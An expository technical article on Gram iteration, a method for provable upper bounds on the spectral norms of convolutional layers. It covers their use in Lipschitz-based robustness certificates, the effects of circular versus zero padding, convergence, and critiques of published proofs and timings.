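# Gram iteration: provable upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of convolutional layers

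## Why certified robustness needs an upper bound on each layer

Gram iteration computes an upper bound on the largest singular value of a matrix. It multiplies the matrix by its conjugate transpose, repeats this on the result, and after a few rounds computes the bound from the size of the entries. It has so far been used mainly in neural networks, especially in the convolutional layers of image classifiers, where the largest singular value measures how strongly a layer can amplify a small change in its input.

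Such changes matter because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained network misclassifies even though they differ from an ordinary image too little for a person to notice. Testing a network against known attacks gives no assurance about attacks that nobody has tried, but a certificate proves, for one particular input, that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of certificate that takes the least computation of those now known, which needs a single run of the network plus one number worked out in advance. Too large a number weakens the certificates, while too small a number can make some of them false.

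### Lipschitz constants and singular values

The number is a Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define it for a function f as the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A constant of 3 means that two outputs never lie more than three times as far apart as the two inputs. A function with a constant of at most 1 never increases a distance, and the literature calls it 1-Lipschitz.

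The Lipschitz constant of a linear map, which multiplies its input by a matrix A, is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. This factor is the largest singular value of A, also called its spectral norm. In two dimensions, the map turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes.

The matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (7, 7) sends the vector (1, 1), of length √2, to (0, 14), stretching it by a factor of 14/√2 ≈ 9.90. It sends the perpendicular vector (1, −1) to (2, 0), stretching it by a factor of about 1.41. The two images are also perpendicular, so they lie along the axes of the ellipse. The singular values are therefore 9.90 and 1.41, and the spectral norm is 9.90. For larger matrices, the singular values can be found from the product AᵀA, whose eigenvalues are their squares (here 98 and 2).

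### From single layers to a whole network

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither ReLU nor adding a fixed vector to a layer's output increases distances. If one step stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the bound for that part is the sum of the branches' Lipschitz constants.

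This bound is usually far too large. It is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but the two layers together never increase any distance, with or without a ReLU between them.

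Scaman and Virmaux measured how far the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants exceeds the true constant of the whole network. They used small ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, where a grid search over the inputs approximates the true constant well. With four layers, the product was 33 and the search gave about 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search gave about 17. They also analysed an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer. Each ReLU then multiplies the excess by about π, so the product is nearly 100 times too large for a network of five linear layers. For AlexNet, an early image classifier of realistic size, the product was 3.62 × 10⁷, probably well above the true value.

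Computing the exact constant would avoid all this. A ReLU network is linear on every region of inputs where the same neurons are active, so its constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices for those regions. But the number of possible activity patterns doubles with each added neuron. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the exact constant is NP-hard to compute even for a two-layer network, so no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this result to other measures of distance and notes that for three layers, even approximating the constant within any given factor is NP-hard. Restricting attention to networks that compute convex functions does not help much, according to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026).

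Exact algorithms do exist. *ExLipBaB* (2026) generalises one of them to a wider class of piecewise linear networks, and argues for exact values in benchmarks and in robustness analyses of small, sensitive datasets, where one computation suffices. For large networks, multiplying per-layer values remains the practical method. The product is a valid upper bound as long as each factor is at least as large as its layer's Lipschitz constant.

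### The margin certificate

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Let y be the predicted class at an input x, and for any other class j let g_j(x) be the gap between the score of y and the score of j. Suppose that g_j, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L_j. A perturbation δ of length at most ε can then lower the gap by at most L_j ε:

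g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j ‖δ‖ ≥ g_j(x) − L_j ε.

If g_j(x) is larger than L_j ε for every other class j, all the gaps stay positive, so y keeps the highest score. The prediction therefore holds for every perturbation shorter than the certified radius, which is the smallest of the ratios g_j(x)/L_j.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) bounds L_j using the Lipschitz constant L of the whole network. The difference between two scores is the inner product of the scores with a vector that contains a 1, a −1 and otherwise zeros. This vector has length √2, so L_j is at most √2 L, and the radius is at least the smallest gap divided by √2 L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no better formula can be derived from L alone, because for some functions with that constant, a perturbation of exactly this length closes the gap.

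Using more information about the network can improve the certificate. A second version by Tsuzuku and colleagues treats the last layer separately. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers by the length of the difference between the two weight rows that produce the competing scores. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bounds the Lipschitz constant of each gap between scores directly, which gives larger radii than the √2 rule.

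The matrix from the earlier example can serve as a classifier with two inputs and two classes. At x = (1, 0.5) its scores are 0.5 and 10.5, so it predicts class 2 with a gap of 10. The gap is 6x₁ + 8x₂, and its Lipschitz constant is the length of the vector (6, 8), which is 10. The certified radius is therefore 10/10 = 1. Because this classifier is linear, 1 is also the exact distance to the nearest input at which the two scores tie. The general formula gives a smaller radius, 10/(√2 × 9.90) ≈ 0.71.

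Suppose a faulty routine returns 8 instead of 10 for the Lipschitz constant of the gap. The certified radius grows to 10/8 = 1.25, and the certificate is false. Moving the input by 1.1 in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest leads to (0.34, −0.38), where the scores are 0.72 and −0.28. The classifier now picks class 1, even though the input is still within the certified radius.

Slack elsewhere in the bound can hide such an error. If the routine had instead underestimated the spectral norm, giving 9 rather than 9.90, the general formula would have given a radius of 0.79, which is still below 1 and therefore true. A product over many layers often contains far more slack than this. But it is hard to know how much slack a particular network has, so a certificate that relies on it is not a proof. Small errors also compound with depth. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 2 per cent too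 low, the product is about a third too low, and every radius is about 50 per cent larger than the correct product would allow.

Such underestimates arise easily. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early inflates the certified radius, as Brau and colleagues warn. Programming errors can cause even worse underestimates. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) rescaled a network's weights to trigger a bug in a published certifier, which then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. They were able to construct adversarial examples for thousands of test images that the program had certified.

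A large gap cannot certify a prediction without a sound Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues tested ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The gap was 10.2 at that image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 146. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Even a sound certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confident but wrong prediction can also be certified.

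### A convolutional layer as a matrix

Standard software can compute the spectral norm of a dense layer, whose weights already form a matrix of moderate size. A convolutional layer is also linear, but its weights are only a compressed description of its matrix.

The input to a convolutional layer is a grid of n × n positions with several numbers, called channels, at each position. A colour photograph has three channels, and layers deep inside a network often have hundreds. Each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs in a k × k window around the corresponding position, taken across all input channels. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so with c_in input channels and c_out output channels, the filter has c_out × c_in × k × k weights. If the whole input is written as one column of c_in n² numbers and the whole output as one column of c_out n² numbers, the layer multiplies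 the input by a matrix with c_out n² rows and c_in n² columns. Most entries of this matrix are zero, and the same few weights recur in a regular pattern.

ResNet18, a common image classifier, has several layers with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, these layers work on a grid of 56 × 56 positions. Each layer has 36,864 filter weights, but its matrix has 64 × 56² = 200,704 rows and as many columns. That is about 40 billion entries, which would take up about 160 gigabytes at four bytes each.

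A singular value decomposition, the standard way to find all the singular values, takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's side. Here that cube is about 8 × 10¹⁵ for one layer, and training changes the weights at every step. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, give a running time of order n⁶m³ for an n × n input with m channels and call the direct approach "impractical for commonly used network sizes". Memory is also a limit. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, built such matrices for 32 × 32 inputs to check their own estimates, and stopped at 32 channels because larger matrices would not fit in memory.

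The matrix also depends on what the layer does at the border, where part of the window falls outside the image. Zero padding surrounds the image with zeros. Circular padding treats opposite edges as if they were joined, so that a window leaving on the right re-enters on the left. For a one-dimensional signal with four positions and a filter with weights a, b and c, the two matrices are:

```
circular padding        zero padding

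   b c 0 a                b c 0 0
   a b c 0                a b c 0
   0 a b c                0 a b c
   c 0 a b                0 0 a b
```

The matrix on the left is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The matrix on the right is Toeplitz, which only needs to be constant along each diagonal. For images, the same patterns appear both in the arrangement of blocks and within each block. The two corner entries alone change the spectral norm. With a = b = c = 1, it is 3 under circular padding and about 2.62 under zero padding.

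Theorists have mostly worked with circular padding, because the Fourier transform greatly simplifies circulant matrices. Sedghi and colleagues present circular padding as an approximation to practical layers, which either pad with zeros or skip the positions at the border. Most deployed convolutional networks use zero padding, so certifying them with a bound for the circular case requires a further argument.

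### The origin of Gram iteration for convolutions

Blaise Delattre, Quentin Barthélemy, Alexandre Araujo and Alexandre Allauzen presented Gram iteration at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. Earlier methods for convolutional layers had sacrificed speed, precision or the guarantee of an upper bound, and the four researchers wanted a method that kept all three. The bound had to be fast enough to recompute throughout training, and differentiable so that training could reduce it. It also had to be deterministic, unlike power iteration, which starts from a random vector. Finally, it had to stay at or above the true spectral norm, however early the computation stopped.

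The 2023 guarantee covered layers with circular padding. Zero padding is more common, and the paper compares the two numerically. A year later Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, three of the four people who wrote that paper, extended the method to layers with zero padding and gave an upper bound for them.

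## Gram iteration on a single matrix, compared with power iteration

Both papers by Delattre and his co-workers start with Gram iteration for an ordinary matrix G and then adapt it to convolutions. The main alternative is power iteration, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats as standard for linear layers. Both methods use high powers of G*G, where G* is the conjugate transpose of G (the transpose, if G is real). Power iteration applies these powers to a vector, while Gram iteration computes the powers themselves.

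### Power iteration

Every matrix G sends certain perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … to perpendicular vectors whose lengths are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Power iteration looks for v₁, the direction that G stretches most:

1. Draw a random vector u and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute w = Gu. The length of w is the current estimate of σ₁.
3. Compute G*w, scale it to length 1, and return to step 2 with this vector as the new u.

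One round multiplies the component of u along each v_i by σ_i², apart from the scaling. The component along v₁ grows fastest, so u turns towards v₁ and the estimate approaches σ₁. In the long run each round multiplies the error by (σ₂/σ₁)⁴, which is close to 1 when the two largest singular values are close together.

The matrix stretches no unit vector by more than σ₁, so the estimate is never too high. Tobler and colleagues also note that the method may fail to converge to σ₁ if the starting vector is perpendicular to v₁. In exact arithmetic it then converges to a smaller singular value, and the error is not visible in the output. A random start makes this very unlikely, but the guarantee is only probabilistic. The classical analysis by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski, which *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently* (2011) cites, concerns convergence in expectation and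 with high probability. Adding a safety margin to the estimate would help only if one knew how far it was below σ₁, which depends on the unknown ratio σ₂/σ₁ and on the random start.

### The Gram bound and its proof

Gram iteration needs no starting vector:

1. Set G₀ = G.
2. Compute G_(j+1) = G_j* G_j, and repeat until N such squarings are done.
3. Return b_N = ‖G_N‖_F^(1/2^N), the 2^N-th root of the Frobenius norm of the last matrix.

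The proof that b_N is an upper bound takes two facts. First, G*G sends v_i to σ_i² v_i, so the singular values of G₁ are the squares of those of G. Every further step squares them again, and the largest singular value of G_N is σ₁^(2^N). Second, the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, so the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the largest of them. Hence

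σ₁^(2^N) ≤ ‖G_N‖_F,

and taking the 2^N-th root of both sides gives σ₁ ≤ b_N. Nothing here requires N to be large, so the computation can stop after any number of squarings and still return a valid bound.

Writing out the Frobenius norm shows what the bound is:

b_N = (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(N+1).

This is the Schatten norm of order p. Order 2 is the Frobenius norm itself, and as the order grows the largest singular value dominates the sum. (An appendix to the 2023 paper gives the order after N squarings as 2^N, which is too low by a factor of two.) If r is the rank of G, meaning the number of its nonzero singular values, the sum has r terms, none larger than σ₁^p. It follows that

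σ₁ ≤ b_N ≤ r^(1/2^(N+1)) σ₁.

With a thousand nonzero singular values, ten squarings therefore overestimate σ₁ by at most 0.34 per cent, whatever those values are.

For a matrix with singular values 3 and 2, the bound starts at √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.606. One iteration squares the singular values to 9 and 4, and the bound becomes √(√(81 + 16)) ≈ 3.138. The table compares the bound with power iteration started from an equal mix of v₁ and v₂.

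| Squarings or rounds | Gram bound | Power iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.606 | 2.550 |
| 1 | 3.138 | 2.859 |
| 2 | 3.014 | 2.969 |
| 3 | 3.0003 | 2.994 |

The version of power iteration in Delattre et al. (2023) scales w to length 1 and returns the length of G*w, which lags half a round behind. On this example, it would give 2.732, 2.932 and 2.986 after one, two and three rounds.

The idea of squaring a matrix to find its dominant direction predates its use in neural networks. In 2024, Delattre and colleagues credited the convergence result for square matrices to a 1991 article by Friedland. The bound is also used outside certification. *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) states it for any power k, as σ₁ ≤ ‖(G*G)^k‖_F^(1/2k), and derives it from Gelfand's formula, a classical result on the growth of matrix powers. Newton-Schulz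 iteration pushes all the singular values of a matrix towards 1, but it works only if none of them is too large initially. The iteration already computes powers of G*G, so the bound takes almost no extra computation. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton-Schulz in Matrix Optimizers*, use it for this purpose in training language models.

### Rescaling without losing the guarantee

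Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large or too small for single precision. If σ₁ is 3, the largest singular value after seven squarings is 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, while the largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Underflow is more dangerous because it can make the bound false. If σ₁ is 0.5, eight squarings shrink it to about 10⁻⁷⁷, which single precision rounds to zero, so the program would return 0 as an upper bound on 0.5.

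Delattre and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each squaring. A running number r, which starts at 0, records the logarithm of everything divided out so far. One step becomes:

1. Replace r by 2(r + log ‖G‖_F).
2. Divide G by ‖G‖_F.
3. Replace G by G*G.

The first line has a factor of 2 because squaring the matrix also squares every scaling factor removed earlier. After N steps the bound is ‖G‖_F^(1/2^N) × exp(r/2^N).

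In the example with singular values 3 and 2, the first division is by 3.606. The squaring then leaves singular values of 0.692 and 0.308, and the square root of the Frobenius norm is 0.870. This is less than σ₁ = 3, so it is not an upper bound until it is multiplied by 3.606, which gives 3.138. Recording a factor even slightly too small can also push the result below σ₁, especially late in the iteration, when the bound is already close to σ₁.

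Tobler and colleagues exploited a bug of this kind in the normalisation step of an earlier certifier's power iteration. Their own certifier uses Gram iteration, implemented in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program records the scaling factors and undoes the scaling in reverse order, and Dafny checks that the returned number is at least the spectral norm. The check takes the two facts behind the bound as axioms and proves the rest about the code itself.

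### How fast the bound approaches the true value

Let e_N be the relative error, b_N/σ₁ − 1. When the largest singular value is unique and σ₂ occurs m times, the error after several squarings is roughly

e_N ≈ m (σ₂/σ₁)^(2^(N+1)) / 2^(N+1).

The exponent doubles at every step, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles too. Successive errors satisfy e_(N+1) ≈ (2^N/m) e_N². Strictly quadratic convergence would require a constant in place of 2^N/m. Because this factor doubles at every step, convergence is slightly slower than quadratic. Delattre and colleagues proved in 2023 that its order is 2 − ε for every ε > 0.

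Gram iteration converges more slowly when the largest singular value is tied. If it occurs k times, b_N tends to σ₁ × k^(1/2^(N+1)), and each squaring only halves the error. In the extreme case of the 512-by-512 identity matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, six squarings still give 512^(1/128) ≈ 1.050, a 5 per cent overestimate, and a seventh gives 1.025. This matters in practice because some robust networks use orthogonal layers, in which all singular values are equal. Near-ties also slow the method down at first. If σ₂ is 0.2 per cent below σ₁, the ratio (σ₂/σ₁)^(2^(N+1)) is still above a third after seven squarings, and rapid convergence begins only after that.

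The 2023 paper treats the tied case correctly. A year later, Delattre and colleagues claimed that for any matrix, and with any matrix norm in place of the Frobenius norm, the error is bounded by a sequence that converges quadratically to zero. This is true for the Frobenius norm when σ₁ is unique, since a constant multiple of (σ₂/σ₁)^(2^(N+1)) is such a sequence. The identity matrix is a counterexample to the general claim. The proof fails in its last step, which divides each term of a bounding sequence by the square of the previous term. This ratio grows without limit because the leading terms in the denominator cancel, but the paper gives its limit as 1/6. In *lip4conv*, the published code for both papers, Delattre also calls the convergence quadratic without conditions.

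The choice of norm affects how fast the bound converges, even without ties. The 2024 algorithm for zero padding uses the row-sum norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This norm also gives an upper bound after at least one squaring. But as N grows, G_N approaches a multiple of the matrix v₁v₁*, whose row-sum norm is usually some number c greater than 1. The bound is then about σ₁ × c^(1/2^N), and its error halves with each squaring. For example, the matrix with rows (2.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 2.2) also has singular values 3 and 2. Its row-sum bounds after three, four and five squarings are 3.067, 3.034 and 3.017, while the Frobenius norm gives 3.0003 after three.

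### Accuracy and running time on random matrices

In 2023, Delattre and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices with Gaussian entries. They computed the true spectral norms with a full singular value decomposition. A negative error means an underestimate.

| Method | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3 × 10⁻² | 1.12 ms |
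| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10.3 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 squarings | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.83 ms |
| Gram iteration, 11 squarings | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.99 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 squarings | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.13 ms |

Gram iteration converged within 15 squarings on every matrix, while power iteration sometimes needed 5,000 rounds. The three Gram errors closely fit the formula e_(N+1) ≈ 2^N e_N². Averages over matrices with different gaps between σ₁ and σ₂ would not fit it so well, and the paper reports a spread only for power iteration, so the three errors probably come from a single matrix with σ₂ about 0.2 per cent below σ₁. On such a matrix, power iteration needs about 275 rounds for each further correct digit.

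Gram iteration is faster because graphics processors (GPUs) perform far more operations per second on matrix products than on matrix-vector products, not because it does less arithmetic. A round of power iteration multiplies the matrix by a vector twice, which takes about 8 million operations at this size. The first squaring in Gram iteration takes 4 billion and each later one 2 billion, so ten squarings need as many operations as 2,750 rounds of power iteration. NVIDIA (2022) lists a peak of 38.7 trillion single-precision operations per second for the RTX A6000, the GPU in this test, and a memory bandwidth of 768 gigabytes per second. A matrix-vector product uses each matrix entry only once after fetching it from memory, which limits it to about 0.4 trillion operations per second. A matrix product reuses each entry many times and can run much closer to the peak.

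Even so, the times in the table are hard to reconcile with the errors. The times are possible in single precision, but an error of 4 × 10⁻¹² requires double precision, since single precision holds only about seven digits. Microway, a hardware vendor, lists the same GPU's double-precision peak as 0.6 trillion operations per second. At that rate, twelve squarings by ordinary matrix multiplication take at least 43 milliseconds, about twenty times the reported figure. Eleven squarings would take at least 40 milliseconds, compared with 104 milliseconds for 1,000 rounds of power iteration, the closest match in accuracy. Gram iteration could still be faster in double precision, but by a factor of at most 2.6, rather than the factor of about 50 implied by the table.

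The 2023 paper has a second set of timings, for square matrices of up to 50,000 rows, which cannot be right for the largest sizes. The paper reports 0.0019 seconds for ten squarings at dimension 10,000 and 0.0040 seconds at dimension 50,000. Ten products of 50,000-by-50,000 matrices need about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take over a minute at the single-precision peak, and eight seconds even at the 309.7 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA quotes for specialised low-precision units under favourable conditions. At dimension 10,000, the minimum times at those two speeds are about 0.5 and 0.06 seconds. The power iteration times are also too short. At dimension 50,000, 100 rounds read a 10-gigabyte matrix 200 times, which takes 2.6 seconds at full memory bandwidth, but the paper reports 0.017 seconds.

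One possible explanation is that the timer stopped before the GPU had finished. A GPU works through a queue of operations while the main program continues. The experiments used PyTorch, and its documentation page *CUDA semantics* warns that timings are inaccurate unless the program waits for the queue to finish. It is unknown whether the timer stopped early here. Either way, these timings are not evidence that Gram iteration is faster on very large matrices.

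Sha and Dokholyan (2021), in *Simple exponential acceleration of the power iteration algorithm*, give better evidence on how the advantage changes with size. They squared random symmetric matrices repeatedly, applied the result to a random vector, and compared this with ordinary power iteration on a 12-core processor without a GPU. Their method returns an estimate, not an upper bound, but most of its computation is the same squaring. It was 65 times faster at dimension 100, 36 times at 1,000 and 11 times at 5,000, although the last figure comes from a single matrix. The decline is expected because the number of operations grows with the cube of the dimension for a squaring and with the square for a round of power iteration.

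Gram iteration also has to store the matrix. Power iteration needs only a routine that applies G and another that applies G*. For a convolutional layer both are convolutions, so power iteration never has to store the 40 billion matrix entries of the ResNet18 layer described earlier. Squaring that matrix directly would be infeasible, so the version of Gram iteration for circular padding first uses a Fourier transform to split the matrix into many small ones.

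### The gradient of the bound

To reduce a layer's spectral norm during training, an optimiser needs the gradient of the bound, which gives the effect on b_N of a small change in each entry of G. Delattre and colleagues derived it in closed form. With N squarings it is

∂b_N/∂G = G (G*G)^(2^N − 1) / ‖G_N‖_F^(2 − 1/2^N).

For N = 0 this reduces to G/‖G‖_F, the gradient of the Frobenius norm. In general, the gradient is a weighted sum of the directions that would increase each singular value separately, where the i-th direction has weight (σ_i/b_N)^(2^(N+1) − 1). In the example with singular values 3 and 2, the weights are 0.83 and 0.55 before any squaring, and 0.999 and 0.002 after three squarings. The optimiser then acts almost entirely on the largest singular value. The spectral norm has no gradient where the largest singular value is tied, but b_N does, and its gradient gives the tied directions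 equal weight.

Dividing G by any positive number leaves the right-hand side unchanged. A program can therefore rescale G to avoid overflow here too, and this time it doesn't need to correct the result afterward. The appendix to the 2023 paper nevertheless includes a final division by the spectral norm, which would give the gradient the wrong length unless that norm is 1.

The formula also saves memory. Automatic differentiation, the usual way to obtain gradients, keeps the intermediate matrices of every squaring until the backward pass. Delattre and colleagues measured both approaches while regularising all the convolutional layers of a network, with six squarings per layer and 224 × 224 images. The explicit formula reduced GPU memory use from 9,770 to 4,322 megabytes for ResNet18, and from 17,152 to 7,088 for the deeper ResNet34. Common implementations of power iteration save memory by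 treating the vectors u and w as constants when they compute the gradient. This gradient is accurate only once u has nearly reached v₁, so stopping early distorts both the gradient and the estimate.

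## From one matrix to a convolutional layer

For the ResNet18 layer described earlier, Gram iteration would have to square a matrix with 40 billion entries. Most of that work would be redundant, because the layer applies the same small filter at every position. If the layer uses circular padding, a Fourier transform removes the redundancy without changing any singular value. No such transform is available for zero padding, so the practical methods bound a slightly larger quantity instead.

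### Circular padding

Take as input a wave across the image grid, with frequency u in one direction and v in the other, and with its own amplitude in each channel. Shifting a wave only multiplies it by a complex number, so a weighted sum of shifted copies is a wave of the same frequency. The layer can therefore change only the amplitudes, and it does so by multiplying them by the matrix

D(u, v) = Σ_p Σ_q K(p, q) e^(−2πi(pu + qv)/n),

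where K(p, q) is the c_out × c_in matrix of filter weights at position (p, q) in the k × k window. This is the frequency matrix. Every input is a sum of waves with n² different frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so the layer acts on each frequency separately. Its singular values are those of the n² frequency matrices taken together, and its spectral norm is the largest of their spectral norms.

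Sedghi and colleagues used this structure to find all the singular values, with a full decomposition of each frequency matrix. Gram iteration replaces the decompositions with a batch of squarings:

1. Pad the filter with zeros to n × n and apply a two-dimensional fast Fourier transform for each pair of input and output channels. This gives all the matrices D(u, v).
2. Apply N rescaled squarings to all the matrices in parallel, with a separate running total for each matrix.
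3. Compute the bound for each matrix, restore its scale, and return the largest result.

Each matrix has a different scale, so the scale has to be restored before comparing the bounds. Each bound is at least the spectral norm of its matrix, so the largest bound is at least the spectral norm of the layer.

In the ResNet18 example there are 56² = 3,136 frequency matrices of size 64 × 64, with 12.8 million complex entries. Only about half of the matrices are needed, because the filter weights are real and so opposite frequencies have the same singular values. Splitting the matrix also tightens the bound. After six squarings, the bound for a 64 × 64 matrix is too high by a factor of at most 64^(1/128), or 3.3 per cent. For the undivided matrix, which has 200,704 singular values, the limit is 10 per cent.

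### Why the circular value can be too low

In the earlier example with three equal weights, the norm was larger under circular padding than under zero padding. The order can also be the other way round. For the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 1, −1) on three pixels, the matrices are:

```
circular padding        zero padding

    1 -1 -1                1 -1  0
   -1  1 -1               -1  1 -1
   -1 -1  1                0 -1  1
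```

The spectral norm is 2 on the left and 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 on the right. The frequency matrix of this kernel is a single number with absolute value |1 − 2cos ω|, where ω is the angle by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next. This value reaches 3 at ω = π, where the wave alternates in sign from pixel to pixel. A wave on a ring of three pixels cannot alternate all the way around, and the closest available frequency gives 2. With zero padding, the signal does not have to wrap around, so it can come closer to alternating.

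Real layers show the same effect. In the 2023 paper's table for ResNet18, one layer has a norm of 4.39 under circular padding and a power-iteration estimate of 4.41 under zero padding. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so the zero-padded norm must be larger than the circular one. The difference is small, but *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that treating other kinds of convolution as circular can cause large errors, and describes Gram iteration as a bound on the circular approximation.

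A bound for circular padding also holds for zero padding if it is computed on a slightly larger grid. If the image is extended with enough zeros that no window reaches from one edge of the image around to the other, circular padding gives the same outputs on the image as zero padding. The zero-padded matrix is therefore the larger circular matrix with some rows and columns removed, and removing them never increases the spectral norm. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) proves this for one channel, and the same argument works for many.

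A 3 × 3 filter needs only one extra row and column, so the ResNet18 layer needs a 57 × 57 grid and 3.6 per cent more frequency matrices. Any larger grid is also valid, but on small images the grid size can noticeably change the result. In the three-pixel example, a ring of four gives 3 and a ring of five gives 2.62.

Let M be the largest spectral norm of the frequency matrix over all real frequencies, including those between grid points. No circular norm exceeds M, so no zero-padded norm does either. The zero-padded norm grows with image size and tends to M, so M is the smallest bound that holds for every image size. For the kernel (−1, 1, −1), M is 3, and the zero-padded norm is 2.997 on 56 pixels and 2.85 on 7 pixels, the width of the grid in ResNet18's last layers.

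Delattre's doctoral thesis, *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (2025), states that a layer that is orthogonal (preserves every length) under circular padding has a norm of at most 1 under zero padding. This is true if the grid has at least 2k − 1 points per side, because the orthogonality then extends to all frequencies, but it can fail on smaller grids. For example, the kernel (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) is orthogonal on a ring of three pixels, but its zero-padded norm is 1.28.

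### Iterating on the kernel

For zero padding, Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2024 to do the squarings on the filter itself. For each pair of input channels, the method slides one channel's weights over the other's, multiplies them where they overlap, and sums over the output channels. At every frequency, the new filter's matrix is the Gram matrix of the old filter's matrix. In the one-channel example, (−1, 1, −1) becomes (1, −2, 3, −2, 1).

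After N such steps, the method adds up the absolute values of all the weights connected to a given channel, takes the largest of these sums, and returns its 2^N-th root. A wave has absolute value 1 at every position, so each sum is at least as large as the corresponding row sum of the frequency matrix at any frequency. The largest row sum of that matrix is at least its spectral norm, which for this filter reaches M^(2^N). The returned value is therefore at least M, and the bound holds for both kinds of padding and every image size.

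For the same reason, the computed estimate cannot converge to the norm of a particular zero-padded layer. In the example, the absolute values sum to 9 after one step, so the estimate is √9 = 3, and it stays exactly 3 after every further step. The true norm on three pixels is 2.41. Delattre and colleagues, however, concluded that the estimate converges to the spectral norm. In their proof, they assumed that the Gram matrix of a zero-padded layer is constant along its diagonals, like the layer's own matrix. On three pixels, its main diagonal is (2, 3, 2), because windows at the border have fewer terms.

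The thesis repeats the theorem but adds that the bound may not be tight, since taking absolute values ignores cancellation between weights. That explains why the bound exceeds M after a few steps, but this excess disappears as N grows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound is at most (c_in s²)^(1/2^(N+1)) times M, where s is the side of the final kernel. For a 3 × 3 filter with 64 input channels, it therefore exceeds M by at most about 11 per cent after six steps. As N grows further, only the difference between M and the finite layer's norm remains, which is usually very small on large images.

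The Frobenius-norm version of the 2024 theorem is wrong as printed. It multiplies the sum of squared weights by k², where k is the side of the original filter, but summing over image positions gives a factor of n². For the 3 × 3 filter formed by the outer product of (−1, 1, −1) with itself, the printed expression after one step is 7.55, which is below the zero-padded norm of 8.11 on a 7 × 7 image. The error does not affect the published algorithm, which uses row sums.

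The main practical difficulty is that the kernel grows. Each step takes its side from s to 2s − 1, so after N steps the side is 2^N(k − 1) + 1. A 3 × 3 filter becomes 17 × 17 after three steps and 129 × 129 after six, more than twice as wide as the 56 × 56 image. With 64 channels, the last kernel has 68 million entries. Computing it directly takes about 4.7 trillion multiplications, even if the program skips the padding zeros, whereas the last round of squarings in the Fourier version takes 0.8 billion complex multiplications.

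*Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) uses the 2024 bound to scale convolutions before Newton–Schulz iteration, which is guaranteed to converge if their spectral norm is at most 1 at the start. Dividing each convolution by an upper bound on its spectral norm ensures this, even if the bound is a moderate overestimate.

### Correcting a coarse grid

The second approach in the 2024 paper multiplies the Fourier method's result by a correction factor that covers the frequencies between grid points. The same factor makes it possible to compute the bound for a large image on a small grid. This saves much computation at high resolution, since a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 frequency matrices.

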